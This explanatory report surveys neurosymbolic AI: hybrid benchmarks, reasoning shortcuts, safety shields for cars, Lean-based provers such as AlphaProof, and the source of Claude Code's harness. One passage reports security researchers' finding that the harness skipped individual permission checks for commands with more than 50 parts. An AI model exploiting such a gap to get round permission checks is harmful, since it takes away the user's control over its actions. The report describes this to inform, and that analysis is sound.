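Delvecchio and colleagues surveyed work from 2017 to 2024 and found similarly mixed results on real-world benchmarks. They compared seven hybrids with neural models, and the hybrids scored higher on two benchmarks and lower on five, often by about 10 points. One of the two leads is doubtful, because the hybrid's response counted as correct if either of its top two answers was right, while GPT-3.5 was allowed only one answer. The survey left out many reported successes because Delvecchio and colleagues judged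 that researchers had designed the tests around the strengths of their own methods.

### A robot arm and the Tower of Hanoi

The comparison that advocates cited most in 2026 comes from Tufts University. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems for controlling a simulated robot arm as it solved the Tower of Hanoi with blocks in place of disks. The neural system was π0, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. The hybrid used a symbolic planner to choose the moves and small neural networks to carry them out.

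| | Hybrid | π0 alone | π0 given the right plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one block | 99.0% | 87.0% | 59.6% |
| Three-block tower | 95.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
| Four-block tower | 78.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy for training | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |

Errors in moving the blocks can explain most of the gap on the three-block puzzle. The puzzle takes seven moves, and π0 completes 87% of single moves, so it would complete seven in a row about 38% of the time (0.87⁷), close to the 34% it achieved. The same calculation gives 93% for the hybrid, which achieved 95%. Duggan and colleagues also report that π0 failed mainly because it missed grasps and target positions, and rarely because it lost track of the sequence.

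The four-block results are better evidence of poor generalisation. The first block should go to the middle platform, but π0 tended to carry it to the right-hand one, which is the correct first move with three blocks. It had apparently memorised that movement, since it did this even when a planner supplied the right instruction at each step.

### What the hybrid got in advance

The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations of stacking, with no written rules and no complete game in its training. A solver used the demonstrations to work out a general rule for moves. Lorang, Lu and colleagues (2025) print such a rule for the Tower of Hanoi in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*, as a list of conditions that must hold before a disk can move. With such a rule, a standard planning program can work out the moves for a fourth block as easily as for a third.

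But the demonstrations came with human-assigned labels and a record of which stacking moves were feasible, and π0 received neither. The hybrid also had a separate detector to locate the blocks, and a user gave its planner the start and goal in each test. Working alone, π0 received only the camera images, the state of the arm and the words "Play Towers of Hanoi".

π0 had advantages too. Its developers had trained it on a large collection of robot data, and Duggan and colleagues then gave it 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games. They left on a default setting meant for a different kind of data, though they found that switching it off did not change the overall pattern.

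The study therefore shows that a system built for this kind of task can outperform a general-purpose robot model on it, using about an eightieth of the training energy. It doesn't show how much the symbols contributed, because the hybrid was also better at moving a single block. In a separate planning test, the language model GPT-5 produced the best possible plan 84% of the time and an invalid one 16% of the time. The researchers didn't run GPT-5's plans on the hybrid's more precise controllers, which would have tested whether the planner needs to be symbolic.

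In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus reads the study as support for Apple's finding that reasoning models collapse on large puzzles. The parallel is loose, since π0 failed most games even with only three blocks, mostly because it lacked dexterity. Marcus concedes that the hybrid is purpose-built and that the neurosymbolic approach is "not a panacea".

Two other robot studies come closer to isolating the effect of the symbolic part. *NS-VLA* (2026) describes a hybrid that splits an instruction into steps and feeds the current step to a neural network without changing the network's design. On a real robot arm, the hybrid succeeded in 60% of 100 trials, compared with 40% for a rival neural system. The hybrid also had an extra round of training based on its successes, so the symbolic part may not explain the whole difference.

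In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model inspects a simulated home and records the few facts relevant to a chore, which a symbolic search uses to find a plan. The system succeeded on 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks in one simulator and 90.3% to 97.8% in another. Models of every size did much worse when they acted directly on what they saw or reasoned in words. The search depends on a formal description of what each action does, which is far easier to write for a simulator than for a real kitchen.

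### Longer numbers and more blocks

Marra and colleagues cite two older studies as encouraging evidence that hybrids can handle larger problems than they trained on. One of them, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Neural-Symbolic Joint Training* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), trained systems to add three-digit numbers shown as pictures, then tested them on longer numbers. Its hybrid, NToC, had to learn the rules of addition as well as how to recognize the digits. The table gives the share of sums each system got completely right.

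| Digits per number | LSTM (neural) | DNC (neural, with a memory) | NToC (hybrid) | DeepProbLog, given the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.6% | 87.6% | 91.2% | 89.7% |
| 10 | 61.1% | 74.8% | 82.9% | 80.9% |
| 20 | 35.1% | 57.1% | 68.6% | ran out of time |

The hybrid's lead grows with the length of the numbers, mainly because errors compound over the columns of a sum. If errors in different columns are independent, the hybrid's error rate per column was 1.8% with 5-digit numbers and 1.9% with 20-digit ones. The DNC's rate was higher but also barely changed, from 2.6% to 2.8%. Only the LSTM became clearly less reliable, with its rate rising from 4.0% to 5.1%.

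The researchers gave every system the digits one column at a time, starting with the ones, which supplied the part of the method that makes length unimportant. The hybrid still learned to add more accurately. When the test reused pictures from training, which made the digits easier to read, its error rate fell to 0.4% per column, compared with about 1.5% for the DNC. The researchers found that most of the hybrid's remaining errors came from misread digits.

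They also trained the systems to choose the best next move in the Tower of Hanoi with five disks and tested them on seven or nine disks. NToC scored 86.1%, ahead of both neural systems (79.3% and 66.7%) and slightly behind DeepProbLog (89.0%), which again had the correct rules.

The other study, *Neural Logic Machines* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2019), trained a system on at most 12 objects and tested it on 50. The system completed every sorting, path-finding and blocks world task, while a neural network with a memory completed 90%, 12% and 0% of them respectively. The system was given no rules. Its layers apply the same small network to every object, pair or triple of objects, and combine the results with operations that correspond to "for all" and "there exists".

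One could fairly call this system a neural network with a well-chosen design, like convolution for pictures. Its input already listed the relations between objects, such as which block was above which, so it never had to interpret a picture. It handles at most about a thousand objects because it stores every relation as a table.

### Puzzles with no neural network at all

Testing a purely symbolic program is another way to measure what symbols contribute. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program built to solve the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. AlexNot searches for short programs that turn the first grid of each example pair into the second. It repeatedly alters its best candidates, guided by hand-written routines that look for patterns such as movement or repetition.

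The system scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, using 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035. This shows that symbolic search can solve some unfamiliar puzzles. Case and Danger compare the score with those of the top three entries in the 2025 contest, but the contest used hidden puzzles, which may be harder than the public ones.

Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the purely neural program that had won that contest with 24.03%. The combination scored 31.53% on the 2026 leaderboard, which suggests that the two programs solve partly different puzzles. But the best systems of 2026 score above 90%, so the symbolic program is far from competitive. They don't recommend going back to purely symbolic AI.

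### Right answers from wrong symbols

The Pathfinder task is to decide whether a line connects two dots. In Richards and colleagues' hybrid, a neural network was supposed to locate the dots and line segments so that a program could check for a path. When they inspected the network's output, they found nearly the same pattern for every picture, with a single dot switched on or off to indicate the answer. The program's logic was sound, but it used dots and lines that weren't in the picture.

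This is a reasoning shortcut, in which a hybrid reaches correct answers while giving its symbols the wrong meanings. The usual illustration, which Marconato and colleagues discuss at length, is a car with the rule

stop if and only if (pedestrian or red light)

The training data are camera pictures labelled "stop" or "go", with no labels for pedestrians or lights. Suppose the network learns to output "red light" whenever it detects a pedestrian or a red light. Every decision is still correct, because both symbols lead to "stop". The fault appears only if someone installs the network in an emergency vehicle, which may pass a red light when no pedestrian is in the way.

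| In the picture | What the network reports | Ordinary car | Emergency vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | Red light | Stops, correctly | Goes, correctly |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stops, correctly | Goes, and hits the pedestrian |

Digit addition has the same problem when there are few examples. Suppose the training data contain only two pairs of pictures, a 4 with a 5 (total 9) and a 3 with a 2 (total 5). A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both totals right, but given a 4 and a 2, it answers 7 instead of 6. There are ten ways to split 9 into two digits and six ways to split 5, so 60 readings fit the data, and only one is correct.

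Marra and colleagues describe an even simpler failure. In a variant of the task, the training data are sets of three pictures in which the first two digits add up to the third, with no totals given. A network that labels every picture 0 always satisfies this rule, since 0 + 0 = 0.

More ordinary testing won't expose these faults, because under the ordinary rule the correct and faulty driving networks make the same decision for every picture and so have the same accuracy. Shortcuts in image classifiers are easier to catch, since a classifier that relies on grass misclassifies a cow on sand. Finding a reasoning shortcut requires comparing the symbols with the pictures or using them under a different rule. Until then, the system's explanations mislead. The car would report that it had stopped for a red light when it had stopped for a pedestrian, and a proof that it always stops for whatever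 it labels a pedestrian would not show that it stops for real ones.

### How to keep the symbols honest

The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols, for instance by marking the pedestrians in a sample of pictures. This works, but it gives up one attraction of hybrids, their ability to learn symbols from the final answers alone.

Better examples can also rule out wrong readings. A pair of 4s with the total 8 forces the network to read 4 as 4, and therefore 5 as 5. Training the driving network on the emergency rule too would force it to distinguish pedestrians from red lights, because the two would then require different decisions. But developers have to think of the right extra task and collect data for it.

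Other methods change the network or its training. One adds a second network that must reconstruct each picture from the symbols the first network assigns to it. This discourages the first network from labelling every picture 0, because the second network would then receive the same input for a 3 as for a 7 and could not reconstruct both. The first network can still consistently swap two digits, since the swapped symbols carry the same information. Developers can also train several networks and treat a symbol as doubtful when the networks disagree about it. This doesn't correct the symbol, but it lets people know not to rely on it.

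Marconato and colleagues conclude that switching to a different neurosymbolic architecture is not enough to avoid reasoning shortcuts, and that finding an effective remedy that doesn't need a lot of labelling remains an open problem. Critics of deep learning object that networks learn whatever pattern fits the training data, and the network in a hybrid system does the same, except that the rules also help determine which patterns fit.

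### What the logic costs

Adding up the probabilities of all the combinations is quick for two digits, which have only 100. Five digits have 100,000 combinations, and two 20-digit numbers have 10⁴⁰. A set of n true-or-false symbols has 2ⁿ combinations.

The exact calculation, known as weighted model counting, is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the ways to make a logical formula true. That count would also show whether the formula can be true at all, and determining that is already a famously hard problem.

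Many practical problems have structure that makes the calculation easier. In column addition, only the carry passes from one column to the next, so a program can deal with each column separately. Each column has 10 × 10 pairs of digits and two possible carries, which makes 200 cases per column and 4,000 for 20 columns. DeepProbLog is designed to exploit such structure by compiling the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Evaluating the circuit takes time proportional to its size, but for some rules the circuit is exponentially large. In Liu and colleagues' test, DeepProbLog still ran out of time on 20-digit numbers.

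The alternative is to approximate: Scallop keeps only the most likely combinations, other systems draw random samples, and some calculate upper and lower limits that narrow until time runs out. Marra and colleagues argue that hybrids can therefore scale, and they point to protein design, where an approximate method trained on thousands of interacting amino acids at once. But approximation can reduce accuracy or weaken the guarantees that made the logic attractive.

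Somebody also has to write the rules, or a program has to learn them, and a wrong rule can do harm. The rule for the car is incomplete, because drivers also stop for fallen trees. Suppose the training data include a picture of a tree across the road with the label "stop". The rule allows only two reasons to stop, so training can make "stop" more probable only by teaching the network to report a pedestrian or a red light that isn't there. Something similar may have hurt the CIFAR-10 hybrid, whose table of facts included things that a picture need not show, such as a plane's wheels, which may be retracted.

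### What a safety shield guarantees

*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) compares building a rule into a system with penalising violations of it during training. In its example, an alarm should sound if there is a burglary or an earthquake. With the rule built in, networks estimate only the two causes and logic calculates the alarm. If the estimates are 0.3 for a burglary and 0.1 for an earthquake, and the causes are independent, the alarm's probability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37, and it can never be lower than that of either cause. With only a penalty, a third network estimates the alarm directly and could still output 0.05 when the estimate for a burglary is 0.3.

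A shield builds in rules for actions. It checks each action that a neural network proposes and blocks any after which an accident might become unavoidable. Suppose a car approaches an occupied crossing at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs

10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres

to stop. If the crossing is 30 metres away and the network proposes to continue for another second, the car will still have 20 metres left, so the shield allows it. At 15 metres, another second would leave only 5, so the shield rejects the proposal and brakes. Because it always acts while the car can still stop, the car never enters the crossing, however badly the network has learned to drive.

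The proof assumes that detection is accurate, that the rule is complete, and that the shield's model of the world is right. A complete rule might also forbid stopping suddenly in front of a lorry. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 20 metres to stop, so a shield that brakes only 15 metres before the crossing will let the car run into it.

If the detector assigns a probability of 0.2 to a pedestrian being present, the shield has to work with risks instead of certainties, and its guarantee is limited by how well the detector is calibrated. Planning further ahead also takes much more computation.

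Developers can use a shield during training too, so that a robot doesn't have to learn by causing accidents. But blocking actions limits what the robot can discover. Delvecchio and colleagues describe simulations in which shields worked better than adjusting the rewards when the rules matched the task exactly. Adjusting the rewards leaves every action open, and it worked better when the robot had to explore.

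## How much do today's strongest AI systems owe to symbolic parts?

The strongest AI systems of 2026 usually combine neural networks with other software. A language model can call calculators and logic solvers while it works on a question, developers use programs to grade its answers during training, and another program carries out its requests when it acts as an agent. Marcus thinks this vindicates what he has argued for decades. His opponents reply that the network makes nearly all the decisions. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "neurosymbolic". Experiments that remove the software have found clear drops in performance on some tasks and none on others.

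### Kautz's types, with current examples

Kautz's six types sort systems by how their neural and symbolic parts fit together.

| Type | How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An ordinary network takes in symbols and puts out symbols | A chat assistant answering without tools |
| 2 | A symbolic search uses a network to choose what to try | AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover |
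| 3 | A network and a symbolic program do different jobs and exchange results | An assistant that writes Python code for an interpreter to run |
| 4 | Symbolic knowledge goes into the training data | LoGiPT, a language model trained on a logic solver's worked solutions |
| 5 | Training penalises the network for breaking logical rules | The Llama models that Calanzone and colleagues trained |
| 6 | The network itself performs true symbolic reasoning | None that researchers agree on |

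d'Avila Garcez and Lamb note that some people would call it a stretch to include type 1. The nearest thing to type 6 may be a reasoning model that writes down rules and applies them, as GPT-6 Astra did in the games of ARC-AGI-3, but nothing guarantees that such a model applies its rules correctly.

One product can belong to several types. For example, an assistant that learned from a solver's output and also calls Python fits types 1, 3 and 4. Kautz's current project is to give language models the ability to use formal reasoning tools, according to the University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page, which also lists his 2025 paper "Tools Are All You Need".

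### How the verdict depends on the definition

In a December 2025 essay, d'Avila Garcez defined neurosymbolic AI by a cycle he had described with Lamb in 2020, in which developers translate networks into symbols and back. Suppose a network learns from pictures to tell which of two towers of blocks is taller. An extraction algorithm turns what the network has learned into the general rule that if A exceeds B and B exceeds C, then A exceeds C. Developers measure how well the rule describes the network, correct it if necessary and build it back into a network, perhaps one that compares handwritten digits. Under this definition, taking in and producing text isn't enough to make a language model neurosymbolic. Language models are also unlikely to qualify soon, because he considers extracting knowledge from networks that large daunting, if not impossible. But he does count an agent as neurosymbolic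 if a model writes a program and the system then executes it.

Eight months later, he and Lamb were among the seventeen researchers who took a much broader view in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026). The paper allows the symbolic part to be any computer program, including one that a language model uses as a tool. It even describes ordinary industrial software as implicitly neurosymbolic when conventional code surrounds a learned model.

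The table applies these definitions to three systems. Gemini Deep Think is the Google DeepMind model that wrote its 2025 Olympiad proofs in ordinary language, and Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent.

| What makes a system neurosymbolic | Gemini Deep Think | Claude Code | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols go in and come out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The network works with some conventional program | No | Yes | Yes |
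| The network works with formal logic | No | Only if the task calls for it | Yes |
| Developers extract rules from the network and build them back in | No | No | No |

The strictest definition of neurosymbolic AI excludes even AlphaProof, which learns from proofs it has found, because nobody has turned its weights into rules. Differences in definition explain how two advocates of neurosymbolic AI could disagree about the same companies in the same year. In his 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus wrote that the cutting edge was quietly moving towards neurosymbolic AI, while d'Avila Garcez wrote that the industry's leaders had not adopted it as a mainstream approach.

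### Solvers and interpreters as tools

A tool takes over the part of a task that a program can do exactly. Yang, Shao and colleagues, in a survey of ways to improve language models' reasoning, describe systems that translate a question into logic and pass it to a solver. Given "every manager has a key" and "Ana has no key", the model might write

for every x, Manager(x) → HasKey(x)

not HasKey(Ana)

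and the solver derives that Ana is not a manager. Solvers keep this accuracy on problems far too large for a person. Marra and colleagues mention some that handle millions of variables.

The model still has to translate correctly. If it reverses the first rule and writes that everyone with a key is a manager, the solver can conclude nothing about Ana. Chiatti and colleagues add that models are often unreliable at choosing the right tool and using its output, and that an early mistake of this kind can cause errors in later steps.

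### Programs that mark training answers

Developers also use symbolic programs to train models. Yang and colleagues describe solvers and search algorithms that produce worked solutions for a network to imitate. In another approach, the network makes its own attempts and a program grades them.

*Leanabell-Prover* (2025) is an example of the second approach. A language model writes several proofs of the same statement, and Lean, the proof checker, tests each one. The training method then compares each proof's reward with the rest of its group. In its usual form it calculates

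Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average R) / standard deviation of R

where Rᵢ is the reward for proof i and Aᵢ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that proof. Suppose Lean accepts two proofs out of eight, and an accepted proof earns 1 and a rejected one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each accepted proof gets +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If Lean rejects all eight, every proof equals the average and the model learns nothing. For this reinforcement training, the developers therefore chose statements that the model had proved between 2 and 16 times in 32 attempts.

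After training, the model can run without Lean, even though feedback from Lean shaped its weights. A user who sees a model reason without tools can't tell how much of its skill came from a symbolic checker.

### How AlphaProof searches

AlphaProof uses Lean both during training and when solving problems. Its developers first needed formal problems to train it on. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), they adapted a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, and the training set grew to 80 million statements. A mistranslated problem is still a well-defined exercise, so these errors do little harm.

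A second network looks for the proofs. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, describes the network's situation at each moment as a set of facts already proved and a goal still to prove. The network proposes a step, and Lean either rejects it or applies it and returns what is left to prove. The exchange might run as follows for a proof that the sum of two even numbers, a and b, is even.

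| The network proposes | Lean returns |
|---|---|
| Write a as 2m and b as 2n | Still to prove: 2m + 2n is even |
| Show that it is twice m + n | Still to prove: 2m + 2n = 2(m + n) |
| Simplify the algebra | Nothing left to prove |

If the network had proposed m × n in the second step, the remaining equation would have been 2m + 2n = 2mn, which is false for most numbers, and the search would have had to go back and try something else. A complete proof gets a reward of 1 and anything less gets 0. Training on these rewards improves the network's later proposals.

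Neither part could do this alone. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and 100 moves are possible at each. A program that tried everything would have to search 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, sequences. A network that narrows each choice to the best three leaves about 3.5 billion. But the network also proposes some wrong steps, and Lean rejects them.

For a hard problem, AlphaProof generates many variants and trains on them before returning to the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. One of the four was solved by only 5 of the 609 contestants, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시* (2025).

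DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works similarly but without a proof checker. A language model writes thousands of candidate solutions as code, and the best tenth become the basis for the next round. It matched the best known solution on most of 67 mathematical problems and found a better one on some.

### Gold medals with and without Lean

DeepMind used Gemini Deep Think for its gold-medal result in 2025 because it wanted to test a general reasoning model instead of a specialized one. Eom Sang-il, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, told Dong-A Ilbo that AlphaProof is slow because it must prove every result that Lean's library lacks, while Deep Think can cite known theorems as a mathematician would. He expects the formal method to get faster as the library grows.

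But Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that searched with Lean, also reached gold in 2025. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes it as a combination of a proof-search network, tree search and a component that reasons informally. The same paper reports that AxiomProver, another Lean-based system, solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, an American university competition. Lean was therefore useful at this level, but not necessary.

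The record is less clear for research problems, because people often announce that Lean has accepted a proof without saying whether Lean helped find it.

| Result | Lean's part |
|---|---|
| 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof | Checked steps during the search |
| 2025 Olympiad, Aristotle | Checked steps during the search |
| 2025 Olympiad, Gemini Deep Think | None |
| A problem in algebraic geometry, December 2025 | Other models wrote Lean versions of the proofs |
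| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | The published proof is in Lean, but its part in the search is unclear |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture, November 2026 | Verified the disproof, but its part in the search is unclear |

The algebraic geometry case is the clearest example of a proof found in ordinary language. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* reports that GPT-5 solved a problem posed by the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt, using techniques from another part of the field. Claude Code and ChatGPT 5.2 produced the formal proofs for the resulting paper. Aristotle and AxiomProver, by contrast, are built to search in Lean. By April 2026 each had formalised solutions to open problems from Paul Erdős's list, though formalising a solution isn't quite the same as discovering it.

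Alpöge and Claude probably formalized at least part of the Riemann proof while they were still searching for it, but his account doesn't show whether Lean's rejections changed the direction of the mathematics. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that his timeline lists mathematical steps from October and November and ends on 16 November, and that he and Claude put the argument into Lean. He published on 20 November. If they had started formalizing only when the argument was complete, they would have needed to produce about four million lines a day.

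Lean undoubtedly helped confirm the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the programs that checked the proof come with formal proofs of their own reliability. The proof also builds on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that a community of mathematicians has written over many years. Mathlib is explicit symbolic knowledge of the kind that critics of deep learning wanted AI to use.

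### What the 98.4% figure measures

An agent needs a program around it, often called a harness, because a language model can only produce text. *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines the harness of Claude Code, whose source had become public. The core of the harness is a simple loop. If a user asks Claude Code to fix a failing test, the model outputs a request to run the test. The harness checks whether it has permission, runs the test and returns the error message. The model then outputs a request to open a file or change a line, and the loop continues until the model makes no more requests.

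Claude Code's source is 98.4% infrastructure and only 1.6% "AI decision logic", according to a widely repeated estimate. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) presents this as the finding of an independent study by Liu and colleagues, but they attribute it to "community analysis" of the source. They use it to illustrate how little of the code concerns the agent's reasoning.

Even if the estimate is right, it can't show how much the symbolic parts contribute to the system's performance, because it counts lines of code and leaves out the model's weights. By the same measure, a website that only passed messages to a language model would be 100% conventional software. Much of Claude Code's harness stores sessions, displays text or shortens long conversations, which is programming but hardly symbolic reasoning. Some of the harness isn't purely symbolic either, since one of its permission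 checks calls another language model.

The permission rules are the strongest candidate for symbolic AI. A rule that forbids an action overrides one that allows it, and the model can't bypass the rule because it can act only through the harness. But the rules protect the user only if the harness applies them. Liu and colleagues cite security researchers who found that, for commands with more than 50 parts, the harness skipped the individual checks and made a single general request for approval. The developers had made this exception because checking every part froze the screen.

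Harnesses vary in how much they direct the model's work. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, compares Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code imposed phases of research, synthesis, implementation and verification, while Codex confined the model to a restricted environment and let it organise the work. Both produced strong results. Codex has since added more structure, including a planning mode and fixed roles for subordinate agents. Liu and colleagues, however, stress how much Claude Code leaves to the model, which still chooses its tools and the order it uses them in.

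### The dispute over credit

Marcus told the Spanish broadcaster Gustavo Entrala in November 2026 that companies have been wrapping their models in conventional programming since late 2023 and don't want to admit it. According to a column about the interview on the news site Infobae, he says they are reluctant because they have staked their pride on neural networks and because a simple story attracts more money. The columnist disagrees that the companies are hiding it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published articles about their harnesses, though they call the work software engineering, and Amazon and Google DeepMind openly use the word "neurosymbolic".

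Marcus doesn't regard the use of harnesses as a failure by the companies. In a post on X, he pointed out that he had called Claude Code "the biggest advance in AI since the LLM". But he also told Entrala that the additions are patches and that the field needs to start again. These views are compatible, since a combined system may be better than a network alone and still be badly designed. The second view does weaken the claim of vindication, though. In 2020 he had asked for systems that acquire abstract knowledge and reason with it over detailed internal models of the world, which is much more ambitious than a harness that manages files and permissions.

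Marcus can also be generous with the label "neurosymbolic". In January 2026, he announced in *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams* that LeCun had completed a "180" by joining what "sounds like" a neurosymbolic company.

The opposing case is that knowledge has moved from the symbolic part of AI systems to the neural part. In the expert systems of the 1980s, people wrote a specialist's knowledge into the rules. The rules in a modern harness contain no knowledge of the subject. In Claude Code, the model reads the error message, generates a hypothesis about the bug and writes the correction.

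Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a February 2026 podcast that he had believed since 2017 that clever new methods matter less than computing power, data and length of training. Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" makes a similar argument, but it doesn't count against every symbolic part. Sutton objected to building in what people know about a subject. He named search, along with learning, as a general method that benefits from more computation, and AlphaGo and AlphaProof count as neurosymbolic in Kautz's scheme because they use search. A Python interpreter contains little knowledge of the kind Sutton objected to, but Mathlib contains a great deal of human mathematics, which makes it a better example for the neurosymbolic critics.

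If Sutton is right, models should need less guidance from their harnesses as they improve. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July 2026 that his team deletes instructions and code with each new model. Apart from the visual interface, he said, nearly everything left concerns safety, permissions and automatic checks. Codex's harness has grown, however, which suggests the opposite. Both may be true if models need less help with planning but companies give them longer and riskier jobs.

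### What happens without the tools

Researchers can measure a program's contribution by removing it and rerunning the test. OpenAI made a similar comparison in August 2024 for answers that had to follow an exact format, like a form with fixed fields. Infobae reports that the answers matched the format 93% of the time with training alone, and 100% of the time when a program blocked any departure from it. The program clearly helped in this case, where people can state the rule completely.

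Writing code helps a model with arithmetic only when the model is bad at it. Kutakh cites an earlier experiment that put much larger numbers into school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by about 70% when models worked in words but by only 14.3% when they wrote programs. But in his own test on GSM-Symbolic, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained nothing from code, whether it wrote one program per problem or worked step by step.

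In one altered problem, about a man buying corn and cannoli, the two coding methods failed on 9 of 11 versions, while reasoning in words failed on 2. Kutakh thinks writing code commits a model to one interpretation, while reasoning in words makes it easier to correct a misreading. Code might well have had the advantage if the calculations had been harder.

Harnesses made more difference on ARC-AGI-3, the set of video games without instructions. ARC Prize tests each model with a minimal harness and with one adapted to the memory features its developer provides.

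| Model (November 2026) | Minimal harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79.3% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.9% | 99.1% |

The columnist compares these gaps with the rise in the best minimal-harness score, from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November, and credits that rise to the models alone. This gives the models slightly too much credit, because by September the standard test also let them carry notes from one action to the next. The adapted harness mainly helps a model remember. Its success is evidence that the software around a model matters, but not that the model needed a logic program to reason for it.

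Tests like these can't divide the credit between parts that depend on each other. Gemini loses 35.2 points without the adapted harness, and the harness would presumably score about zero without Gemini, so the losses add up to far more than the 99.1 points the two score together. Some losses are also predictable, since a coding agent that can't open files will fix no bugs, however well it reasons.

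A model also keeps what it learned from training with a tool after the tool is removed. To measure the effect of training with a checker like Lean, researchers would have to train two copies of a model with the same data and computing power, rewarding one when Lean accepts its proofs and the other when a neural grader does, and then test both without Lean. Comparing Deep Think and Aristotle at the 2025 Olympiad is a poor substitute, because the two systems differed in much more than their use of a proof checker.
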